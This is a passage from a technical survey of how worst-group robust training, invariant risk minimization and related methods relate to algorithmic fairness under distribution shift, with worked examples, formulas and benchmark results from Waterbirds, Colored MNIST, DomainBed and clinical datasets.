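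Kirichenko and colleagues argue that developers who have validation data with group labels should train on it, as last-layer retraining does, instead of only tuning with it. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues report that developers can also select models without group labels, and that choosing the one with the best accuracy on its worst class works surprisingly well. This makes sense for a dataset like CelebA, where the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class.

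Newer methods rely less on group labels, but some still need them. *ProME* uses none in the main training stage, but it uses group-labeled validation data to fit and tune the last layer and to choose among versions of the network. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for earlier methods with the same access to labels.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds likely minority examples by their position relative to the class averages. For example, if color is a strong spurious feature and most circles are red, a purple circle will lie closer to the average of another class than to the average circle. The paper reports an average gain of about 20% in worst-group accuracy over ERM. In its theoretical model, the method works only if the spurious feature is at least about 1.05 times as strong as the real feature when it matches the label 95% of the time,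 and about 2.2 times as strong when it matches 60% of the time. Minority examples are therefore harder to find this way when the correlation is weaker, and results on MultiNLI suggest that balancing also does worst in that case.

### Whether the benchmarks resemble real shifts

Spurious correlations also occur outside benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that were supposed to detect pneumonia but relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals placed in their X-rays. It is less clear how much success on Waterbirds or CelebA carries over to such cases. Since a few hundred or a few thousand examples were enough to do well on these datasets, Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the tasks may be too easy or that existing methods waste much of the data. They also ask whether the benchmarks reflect a real problem.

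The results also vary widely between papers. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 64% in the 2019 comparison, 75% in the last-layer study and 86% in the balancing study. Because results for the same method differ by 22 points, it is hard to put much trust in a lead of two or three points for one method over another.

*Change is Hard* is the broadest comparison, with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. Yang and colleagues found that the methods improved worst-group accuracy when an attribute was spuriously correlated with the label or when one class was rare. The methods helped little or not at all when an attribute was merely rare, or when some of its values never appeared in training. Waterbirds and CelebA therefore test the kind of shift on which these methods do best.

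The benchmarks also provide plenty of labels and minority examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods under conditions closer to those of medical imaging. Data were scarce, and the spurious correlation was extremely strong and just as strong in the validation set. With so few minority examples, model selection was unreliable. The study ran each method that needs group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool that clusters explanations of a model's decisions. The tool performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

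Methods based on such explanations generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates slightly altered images that change a model's decision and adds them to the training data. The ranking warrants caution because Bender also helped to develop the winning method, and because the study applied Group DRO to a network that was already biased, whereas its designers used it from the start.

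Such repairs can do little against shifts other than the one they target. In a further test, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. This clearly improved its accuracy on new backgrounds, including paintings. It helped only slightly on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, because the main change there is not in the background.

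### Protecting the worst group by other means

One of the three claims for DRO as common ground was that a single training method improves both fairness and robustness in practice. When the groups are known, one method can raise worst-group accuracy, whether people read that number as fairness or as robustness. The method need not be Group DRO, except perhaps on data like MultiNLI, where last-layer retraining came within three points of matching it. Raising worst-group accuracy has held up better as a goal than Group DRO has as a way to reach it, and two papers from November 2026 pursue that goal without a worst-case training objective.

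Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, study models that return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Developers set a threshold on held-out data so that a chosen share of the sets, here 90%, contain the true label. Coverage is the share that actually do. In one Waterbirds experiment, an ordinary model's sets had 89% coverage across all test images but only 51% for waterbirds on land.

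Like ERM, a shared threshold works poorly for small groups because it is fit to an average over all the data. Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the data used to set the threshold. If the threshold covers 51% of them and 91% of everything else, overall coverage is still $0.025\times51\%+0.975\times91\%$, or 90%. Giving each group its own threshold raised worst-group coverage to 85% without changing the model. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate ones.

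That result undermines robust training less than the paper's title suggests. In the same Waterbirds setting, last-layer retraining also reached 85% with a shared threshold. Separate thresholds achieve high coverage almost by construction, partly by returning larger sets. The average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28, and a set containing both of the two possible labels is uninformative. With separate thresholds, the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM in five of the six settings that allowed a comparison, so robust training still helped.

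The thresholds also require the group attribute when the model is in use, whereas Group DRO needs it only in training. Octadion and colleagues found that a predicted attribute usually works nearly as well, with worst-group coverage within two points in 30 of 34 cases. They advise against predicting a protected attribute to decide individual outcomes.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, change the data instead, and ask whether equal groups are the only good training mix. In a simplified mathematical model with four groups, they calculated the average of the four group accuracies for about 118,000 mixes. Perfect balance scored 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes scored above 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced. They report the same pattern in experiments on images and text.

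This matters for DRO because, according to Słowik and Bottou, DRO's main contribution is to find the right weights for the groups. If many mixes of groups do almost equally well, approximate weights will often be good enough. Pan and colleagues use their model to estimate which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest, and that change often does not make the groups more balanced. A team with money for another thousand labeled photographs could use such an estimate to decide which group's photographs to collect first.

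## 2019 to 2026: domains never seen in training

Group DRO's guarantee does not cover a new hospital whose data are not a mixture of the training hospitals' data. Researchers in domain generalization wanted methods that would also work at such hospitals, and several of the methods they developed are closely related to methods in fairness research.

### A shift that no mixture covers

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a small test of this problem, Colored MNIST, from a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that reads every digit's shape perfectly is right 75% of the time. They also colored each digit red or green, usually to match its label. They call each source of data an environment, and the environments differ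 only in how often color and label agree.

| Environment | Accuracy of a rule based on color | Accuracy of a rule based on shape |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 80% | 75% |
| Second training environment | 90% | 75% |
| Any mixture of the two | 80% to 90% | 75% |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% |

On the worst mixture, the color rule scores 80% and the shape rule 75%, so Group DRO selects the color rule, as ERM does. Its guarantee holds, since the color rule scores at least 80% on every mixture of the training environments. But the test environment isn't such a mixture, because writing it as a combination of the training environments requires weights of 8 and −7 ($8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%$), and a mixture can't have negative weights.

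Neural networks behave much as this arithmetic predicts. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) reports test scores of 17.1% for ERM and 22.3% for Group DRO, both far worse than guessing.

### Requiring the same predictor everywhere

Invariant risk minimization looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, in the hope that it will stay the same in new ones. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $L_e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, the problem is

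$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e L_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ is the best classifier on top of } \Phi \text{ in every environment } e.$$

Color fails this condition. The label agrees with the color 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier that estimates the label's probability from color is best in both. The label agrees with the shape 75% of the time in both environments.

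The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the model's output by a number $w$, fix $w$ at 1, and measure how fast the loss in each environment would change if $w$ moved:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[L_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d\,L_e(w\cdot\Phi)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Suppose a color-based model always reports 85% confidence. It is overconfident in the first environment, where shrinking its outputs would lower the loss, and underconfident in the second, where enlarging them would lower the loss. Squaring the two slopes keeps them from canceling, so the model is penalized in both environments. A shape-based model with 75% confidence has no penalty in either.

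Another of their examples has an outcome $Y$ with one measured cause, $X_1$, and one measured effect, $X_2$. The two training environments differ in how noisy the data are. The best linear model for either environment, or for any mixture of them, gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. If a new clinic's instrument adds 100 to every reading of $X_2$, the predictions are off by more than 90. A model that uses only $X_1$ is less accurate in training but is unaffected by the change, and its coefficient is the same in both environments.

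On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization reached 66.9% in the comparison by Krueger and colleagues, against a ceiling of 75%.

### Extrapolating beyond the mixtures

Krueger and colleagues stayed closer to DRO. Their method, risk extrapolation, keeps the maximum over weighted combinations of the environments' losses but allows negative weights, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_e \lambda_e L_e(\theta).$$

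With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is Group DRO. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the uncertainty set extends further past the training environments in the directions in which they differ. In the digit example, the color rule has error rates of 20% and 10%. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, its combined error is $1.5\times20\%-0.5\times10\%=25\%$, the same as the shape rule's. Any $\lambda_{\min}$ below −0.5 therefore makes shape the better choice, even if the set doesn't include the test environment.

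In practice the researchers preferred a simpler version, which minimizes the sum of the environments' losses plus a multiple of their variance. It scored 68.7% on the test digits, which came from an environment not seen in training. That was 46 points higher than Group DRO, but its training accuracy was 17 points lower, at 71.5% compared with 88.9%.

This changes the relation to fairness, because risk extrapolation moves toward equal loss across groups, a parity criterion, by raising the loss in the environments where the model does best. Krueger and colleagues point out that equal loss is the goal in fairness research, whereas they use it to do well in new environments. Max-min fairness would favor the color rule here, since that rule gives lower loss in both training environments.

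Risk extrapolation has trouble when some environments are noisier than others. A high loss may mean that the model has neglected an environment or that no model could do better there, and the method treats both cases alike. It can therefore make predictions equally bad everywhere. It did poorly on simulated data of this kind, where invariant risk minimization has an advantage. Both methods are also sensitive to their settings. The researchers tried 340 random settings on harder versions of Colored MNIST, where the mix of digits or shades also differed between environments. In the most difficult cases they report, invariant risk minimization never beat guessing, and risk extrapolation beat it in only 2% to 24% of trials.

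### Fairness methods and their counterparts

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, systematically set out the parallels between algorithmic fairness and domain generalization. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) summarized the paper under the title of an earlier version, "Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization." They match sensitive groups in fairness to environments in domain generalization, and they match methods that equalize or optimize the same quantity. The table lists the main correspondences.

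| Quantity | Domain generalization | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loss in every group | Risk extrapolation | Equal risk across groups |
| Lowest possible loss for the worst known group | Group DRO | (none listed) |
| Lowest possible worst-case loss, groups unknown | DRO over a ball | Fairness without demographics |
| Same average outcome in every group, given the same features | Invariant risk minimization | Group sufficiency |
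| Same average prediction in every group, given the same features and true label | Matching features across environments within each class | Equalized odds |

Max-min fairness would fill the empty cell. Group sufficiency is the most important entry for new domains. A risk score satisfies it if, among patients with the same score, the same share are ill in every group. If the groups are hospitals rather than demographic groups, invariant risk minimization imposes the same condition on its features.

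So fairness and robustness still have a formal link outside the set of mixtures, but it joins robustness to a parity criterion instead of to max-min fairness. This link is also weaker, because the mixture identity is proved for every possible change in proportions, whereas a score that satisfies group sufficiency at five hospitals may violate it at a sixth. Researchers have worked out causal conditions under which a fairness criterion and invariance coincide, but those conditions are extra assumptions about how the data arose.

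A later thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023), gives another reason not to equate fairness with robustness. In a stratified society, social status is often a strong predictor, so avoiding predictions based on demographic characteristics may reduce overall accuracy. Robustness alone gives no reason to discard a feature that predicts well in every environment, even if using it is unjust.

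### Inferring the environments

Invariant methods need environment labels, which developers may not have. Creager and colleagues borrowed an idea from fairness without group labels, where training guards against the worst possible grouping. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary ERM model as a reference.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that its invariance penalty is as high as possible.
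3. Train a new model on those environments with invariant risk minimization or Group DRO.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on color. The split that most exposes this puts the images whose color agrees with the label in one environment and the rest, about 15%, in the other. The rate of agreement between color and label then differs between environments by 100% to 0%, a much larger gap than 90% to 80%. The next table gives test accuracy for Colored MNIST and Adult-Confounded, and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets.

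| Dataset | ERM | Inferred environments | Environment or group labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

Adult-Confounded comes closest to a test of fairness and robustness together. It uses census records to predict income, with four groups defined by race and sex. The researchers altered the data so that the relationship between group and income in training was reversed in the test. Their method beat adversarially reweighted learning, the label-free fairness method of Lahoti and colleagues, which scored 61.3%, and gave better-calibrated probabilities on the test data.

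These are large gains, but the splits work by turning a new domain back into a subpopulation shift. The Colored MNIST test environment is a mixture of the two inferred environments, though not of the two original ones. It draws 10% of its images from the inferred environment where color and label agree and 90% from the other. This is possible only because the training data already contain some images with the "wrong" color. Splitting the data from known hospitals cannot produce images from a scanner that none of them owns.

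The method also needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the digit labels, shape became a better predictor than color. ERM then learned shape and did well, but environment inference failed because it treated shape as the spurious feature.

### How much variety invariance requires

A feature that is stable across a few environments may still vary in others. In a made-up example, two scanner artifacts track the diagnosis with strengths 1 and 2 at one hospital and 2 and 1 at another. Their sum tracks it with strength 3 at both, so it looks invariant. At a third hospital, the strengths are 1 and 0, so the sum's strength falls to 1 and a model that relies on it makes errors. Training on all three hospitals would reveal that the sum is unstable. Barring coincidences, a misleading combination exists whenever there are no more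 environments than artifacts, so a dozen artifacts would require at least thirteen hospitals.

The formal guarantees have similar requirements. For linear models with $d$ input features, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires at least $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $r$ is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With 100 features and $r=10$, that is 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a comparable result for nonlinear models. The linear theorem of Krueger and colleagues requires three distinct interventions on each feature, or 300 for 100 features.

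*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) showed that the practical penalty has several optima on some nonlinear datasets. According to Creager and colleagues' summary of the result, not all of these optima give invariant predictors. A developer could therefore train a neural network to the lowest possible penalty and still have a model that relies on a shortcut.

*FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) proves more, under the key assumption that any relation that varies across all possible environments already varies among the training ones. Its method keeps only representations whose relations to the outcome, and among their own components, are the same in all training environments, and then fits the most accurate predictor it can. The assumption barely holds for Colored MNIST. If color had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, there would have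 been no sign in the data that it was unreliable.

Under that assumption, the method has the lowest possible worst-case error across all environments, including unseen ones. If the models it considers meet a further condition, it is also perfectly calibrated in every environment, meaning that when it predicts a value, the average outcome equals that value. Li and Zhang treat this calibration as a fairness criterion, since an environment can be a demographic group. They also prove that ERM and worst-group training can be miscalibrated and that their worst-case error is strictly higher, by an amount that grows with the strength of the spurious correlation.

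This is a strong theoretical case for a single method that is both fairer and more robust in new environments. But nobody can check the assumption without data from the unseen environments, the efficient algorithm is for linear models, and the experiments use synthetic data and MNIST.

Other assumptions favor ERM. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, model the problem as a repeated game in which an adversary keeps presenting new test distributions, made by reweighting the training groups. They prove that ERM, or a version with added noise, is the best possible strategy both inside and outside the set of mixtures, although extrapolation is computationally much harder. The two results are compatible because other methods beat ERM when some features are stable and can be identified from the training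 data, while ERM is hard to beat when developers can't count on that.

### Tests against well-tuned ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how much these methods help in practice. Its test suite, DomainBed, had seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM, Group DRO and invariant risk minimization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the invariant risk minimization paper, hid one domain of each dataset, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method reliably did better than ERM.

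Their ERM models also beat the best published results of specialized methods on four standard datasets:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work and trained on randomly cropped and recolored copies of the images, so these margins don't show that ERM is the better objective. The margins suggest that such choices matter at least as much as the objective. Random recoloring, for example, directly adds some of the variety that the training domains lack. The researchers left it out of the two digit datasets, where it would have relied on knowing how the test domains differ from the training domains.

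Pretraining probably also helped. PACS contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. ERM scored 97.8% when photographs were the hidden domain, but only 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so the photographs in PACS were hardly a new domain.

Choosing settings is especially hard when the test domain is unknown. The usual approach is to keep the model that is most accurate on held-out examples from the training domains. In the original Colored MNIST setup, this selects the wrong model, because a model that relies on color is 80% to 90% accurate on those examples, while one that relies on shape is 75% accurate. Holding out one training environment at a time also selects the color model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

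Their point applies to the successes on Colored MNIST. Krueger and colleagues tuned settings on the test set for some of their results there, which reached accuracies of up to 68.7%. They also ran risk extrapolation in DomainBed, which hides each of the three environments in turn. With settings chosen using only the training domains, it averaged 52.1%, compared with 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for invariant risk minimization. A model that relied on shape would have scored about 75% whichever environment was hidden. On three datasets of ordinary images, the three methods were within 1.4 points of one another.

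The *WILDS* collection of Koh and colleagues supplies more realistic data, but its datasets test different kinds of shift. On its version of CivilComments, Creager and colleagues found that Group DRO with group labels beat ERM by about 8 points. All of that dataset's groups appear in training, so the result is good evidence that worst-group training helps on known groups, but not that it helps on new domains.

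There is therefore little experimental evidence that one training method makes models both fairer to groups and more reliable in new places. DomainBed is from 2020 and its networks are small by current standards, so some newer method may do better on large pretrained models. Still, recommending Group DRO for an unseen hospital requires evidence from hospitals left out of training, not just high worst-group accuracy at the hospitals included in it.

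### When the sources stay but their labels change

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, May 2026) extends DomainBed to text and to provenance shift, an easily overlooked shift in which the sources of data stay the same but the relation between source and label changes. In one example, a model is trained to detect mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites, one of which chose its training notes to include many such cases. The model learns to recognize that site's writing style and treats it as a sign of substance abuse, so it raises too many false alarms once the site sends in ordinary notes.

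In their main experiments, the researchers made positive labels about four times as common in one source as in the other in the training data, and reversed this ratio in the test data. They chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the reversed test data for some of the methods, averaged over two clinical datasets and one hate speech dataset.

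| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57% |
| Group DRO | 57% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 59% |
| Last-layer retraining | 60% |
| Repeating examples to balance the data | 64% |
| Discarding examples to balance the data | 65% |

Balancing the data so that the source no longer predicted the label worked best, as it had on several of the earlier benchmarks. The pattern was similar when the researchers used sex, race or genre of text instead of source.

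Both sources appear in training, so this doesn't test unseen domains. If each group combines a source with a label, the reversed test is a mixture of the training groups in new proportions, and the worst-case guarantee covers it. If the groups are just the sources, as in DomainBed, no mixture of them reverses the relation between source and label, and there is no more reason to expect Group DRO to succeed than there was on Colored MNIST. Developers who expect this kind of shift should define groups by source and label together, or balance the data on both.

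Tan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on data like the training data was a poor predictor of accuracy after the shift, and that the size of the shift was a much better one. Across test sets with different relations between source and label, shift size accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three main datasets. A hospital could therefore test its model on several artificially shifted samples before deployment, fit a line to the results, and use incoming labeled cases to estimate when accuracy was about to become unacceptable.

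## 2019 to 2026: when fairness and robustness ask for the same thing

Much of the research on fairness under distribution shift concerns parity criteria rather than the worst group's loss. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model flags, to be equal across groups. Equalized odds, also called separation, requires equal false positive rates as well. A model can satisfy any of these criteria on its training data but violate it in a new population.

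### Equal error rates in a new population

Suppose a model flags patients with strong symptoms and clears patients with weak ones. Of those with strong symptoms 80% are ill, and of those with weak symptoms 20% are. At the first hospital, half of group A and half of group B have strong symptoms, so the model has the same error rates for both. Group A is alike at every hospital, but group B differs at two others:

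- At the second hospital, only 20% of group B have strong symptoms, though a given symptom still means what it did. This is a covariate shift.
- At the third, 80% of group B are ill instead of half, but the ill have the same symptoms as before, and so do the healthy. This is a label shift within the group.

| Patients | All flagged | Ill flagged | Healthy flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
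| Group A anywhere, group B at the first hospital | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B at the second hospital | 20% | 50% | 6% | 80% |
| Group B at the third hospital | 68% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

At the second hospital, the model misses half of the ill patients in group B, compared with a fifth in group A. Worst-group accuracy over A and B is still 80%, so a developer who tracked only that number would not notice the problem. At the third hospital, the model still satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity.

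### Parity without target labels

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that correcting for distribution shift and unfairness with separate methods can give worse results than tackling the two together.

Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, combine them for cases like the second hospital. They assume labeled data from the source population, where the model is trained, but only inputs and group memberships from the target population, where it will be used. Without target labels nobody can count the ill patients whom the model misses, so an imaginary adversary supplies the labels:

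$$\min_{P}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[-\log P(y\mid x,a)\right]+\mu\,\mathrm{Gap}_{Q}(P).$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability for each label, given the input $x$ and group $a$, and $Q$ is the adversary's. $\mathrm{Gap}_Q(P)$ is the difference in true positive rates between the groups if the adversary's labels were correct, and $\mu$ is the weight on that gap. The adversary must match certain averages from the source data that relate features to labels, and an estimate of the number of positives in each target group. This is a form of DRO in which the uncertainty set fixes the target inputs and varies only their labels.

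The method makes a model's predictions less confident for unfamiliar inputs. Without the fairness term, it multiplies the log-odds of each prediction by the ratio of the input's frequency in the source to its frequency in the target. A patient who would get an 88% probability of illness when that ratio is 1 gets 55% if such patients are ten times as common in the target as in the source.

The training problem has a convex form, so the algorithm can find the best solution. A search over $\mu$ brings the gap to zero for the adversary's labels, but this does not bound the gap for the real labels. Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including COMPAS and a German credit dataset, and drew source and target samples from each so that their inputs differed. The method had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of 12 comparisons, and in four of those it also matched or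 beat the best alternatives on prediction error. On a drug-use dataset, the results depended heavily on how well the researchers estimated the frequency ratios.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, need no target data, but they do need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph includes a variable $C$ for the place where the data come from, with arrows to whatever differs between places. They then look for a set of features $S$ that meets two conditions:

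1. Given $S$, the label $Y$ is independent of $C$, so the features have the same meaning everywhere.
2. Given the label and the group $A$, the features $S$ are independent of $C$. This is the version for equalized odds. For demographic parity, $S$ must be independent of $C$ given the group alone.

The second hospital meets the first condition and fails the second, because ill patients in group B have weaker symptoms there.

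In one example, age group and exposure to the virus affect whether someone gets flu, and flu and age group affect body temperature. Clinics differ in their mix of ages and in how accurately they measure temperature. Temperature helps predict flu, but its relation to flu changes from clinic to clinic, so the method drops it and keeps age and exposure. In simulations with large shifts, dropping temperature kept accuracy stable but made the model less fair. Adding an equalized-odds constraint, enforced only on the source data, restored fairness with little loss of accuracy. When the shifts were small, dropping temperature reduced accuracy with little benefit.

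If both conditions hold, the constrained model has the lowest worst-case error of any fair model over all populations that satisfy them. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal true negative rates, but not full equalized odds. It is again a DRO result, but a causal graph defines the uncertainty set instead of a radius. The set can include very large shifts, but it excludes changes in the direct causes of the outcome. For some graphs, no suitable features exist.

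Singh and colleagues also predicted acute kidney injury from the records of about 24,000 patients. They cut the share of women in the source data from 40% to 25% and deleted a blood test from half of the target records. A model that left out that test and added the fairness constraint violated equalized odds 47% less than a model that only left out the test, but it scored 0.8% lower on a measure of predictive performance. Both shifts were artificial, and the source and target patients came from one database. Checking the two conditions requires labeled target data, except for demographic parity, so the result depends on whether the graph is right.

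### Worst-case training with a parity penalty

Developers often have neither target data nor a causal graph. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, propose FairDRO, which applies a version of Group DRO to each class separately. It takes the worst case over a chi-square ball of group weights, centered on equal weights, and allows the weights to be negative. For group losses $L_a$ within one class,

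$$\max_{q}\sum_a q_aL_a=\bar L+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(L)},$$

where $\bar L$ is the average of the group losses, $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ is their variance and $\rho$ is the radius. With the 0-or-1 loss, the last term is a penalty on differences in accuracy between groups with the same true label. For two classes, those differences are zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds.

Raising $\rho$ moves the objective from max-min fairness toward parity. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.4. At $\rho=1$, the worst-case weights are 0 and 1, and the objective is 0.4, as in Group DRO. At $\rho=4$, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5, and the objective is 0.5. Raising the better group's loss to 0.3 would then lower the objective to 0.45, even though neither group is better off. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, but does so to generalize to unseen domains.

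Jung and colleagues report that their method achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on all their tabular, image and text benchmarks. The method uses no information about a target population, and its theory concerns parity on the training data, so it gives no guarantee after a distribution shift.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, do aim at parity after a shift. They point to income models that were fair in one US state but lost both accuracy and fairness in others. Their objective is the ordinary training loss plus a worst-case fairness penalty, which for demographic parity is

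$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{B}}\ \sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{P(\hat y=i,\,a=j)}{\sqrt{P(\hat y=i)\,P(a=j)}}.$$

The sum measures how strongly the prediction $\hat y$ depends on the group $a$, and equals 1 when the two are independent. If A and B are the same size, it equals 1 at the first hospital and about 1.10 at the second. $\mathcal{B}$ is a ball around the value of $M$ in the training data, so the method guards against any shift that moves $M$ by less than the ball's radius.

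The method needs neither target data nor a causal graph. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn prove that the training algorithm converges even with small batches, and they show that parity can carry over to the target with a suitable radius and penalty weight. They also test the method on real datasets with distribution shifts. The user has to choose the radius in advance, as with any uncertainty ball.

### How far a fairness gap can grow

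An organization that already has a model may only want to know how unfair it could become. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, bound this for any fixed model. Let $\Delta$ be the fairness violation, $B_g$ the largest plausible shift in group $g$, and $L_g$ the fastest rate at which that shift can increase the violation. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}\ \le\ \Delta_{\text{source}}+\sum_g L_gB_g .$$

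If the increase has diminishing returns, $L_g$ can be the rate at zero shift, which is often easier to compute.

For demographic parity, one can measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. The share of a group that a model flags can't change by more than this, so $L_g$ is 1. For group B, the second and third hospitals are both at distance 0.30 from the first, and the bound allows a gap of 30 percentage points. The real gap is 30 points at the second hospital and 18 at the third. The bound is exact at the second hospital but too high at the third because it depends only on the size of the shift.

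Chen and colleagues also derived bounds for covariate shift and label shift and compared them with US census data, using income classifiers trained on 2014 data and applied to 2018 data. They could estimate useful bounds even when the assumptions of covariate shift or label shift held only approximately. The bounds still require a credible limit on the shift in each group.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, audit models with a Wasserstein ball instead. They begin with a more basic difficulty, that fairness measurements can vary widely even without a shift. When they repeatedly drew 1,000 people from standard datasets, the measured fairness of a fixed model often changed a great deal. Their audit therefore reports the largest violation over every distribution in the ball:

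$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\delta}\ \left|F(Q,\theta)\right|,$$

where $\hat P$ is the sample, $F$ is the violation and $\delta$ is the radius. The violation jumps whenever a person crosses the decision boundary, so the usual DRO theory for smooth losses doesn't apply. Ehyaei and colleagues derive a form that a computer can solve and prove that, for a suitable radius, the audit of a finite sample also covers the population with high probability. On standard benchmarks, it gave stable assessments under distribution shift.

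Moving one person across the boundary uses the same amount of the ball's budget in any group, but it changes a small group's error rate more. If a group has 20 ill patients, one more missed case lowers its true positive rate by 5 percentage points. Other things being equal, the audit is therefore strictest for small groups, where ordinary measurements are also least reliable.

The ball lets people's features change but fixes the share of people with each combination of group and label. This doesn't affect equalized odds, since the error rate among the ill doesn't depend on how many are ill, but it is a serious restriction for demographic parity. The third hospital violates demographic parity only because more of group B are ill, and no ball of this kind contains it, whatever its radius.

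### When the label causes the input

The third hospital also illustrates when fairness and robustness coincide. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study models that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. In their causal graph, pneumonia causes signs of disease in the lungs, and both those signs and the patient's sex affect the X-ray. Pneumonia and sex are correlated, perhaps because of how the hospital selects patients, but neither causes the other.

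The shifts they consider change the proportion of women among patients with pneumonia and among healthy patients, while the overall rate of pneumonia and everything else in the graph stay fixed. A model is risk invariant if its expected loss is the same after every such shift. Let $R_{vy}$ be the expected loss for patients of sex $v$ with label $y$. The total loss is

$$R=\sum_{y}P(y)\big[P(v{=}0\mid y)\,R_{0y}+P(v{=}1\mid y)\,R_{1y}\big].$$

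Separation requires predictions to have the same distribution for both sexes among patients with the same label, so $R_{0y}=R_{1y}$. The loss then doesn't depend on the proportions of men and women, so a model that satisfies separation is risk invariant.

The key condition is that the X-rays of, say, women with pneumonia look the same before and after the shift, which the mixture identity also required. These shifts produce mixtures of the four groups formed by sex and label, with the share of each label held fixed. Group DRO over those groups lowers the highest loss on any mixture of them, while separation keeps the loss constant across the mixtures with those fixed label shares.

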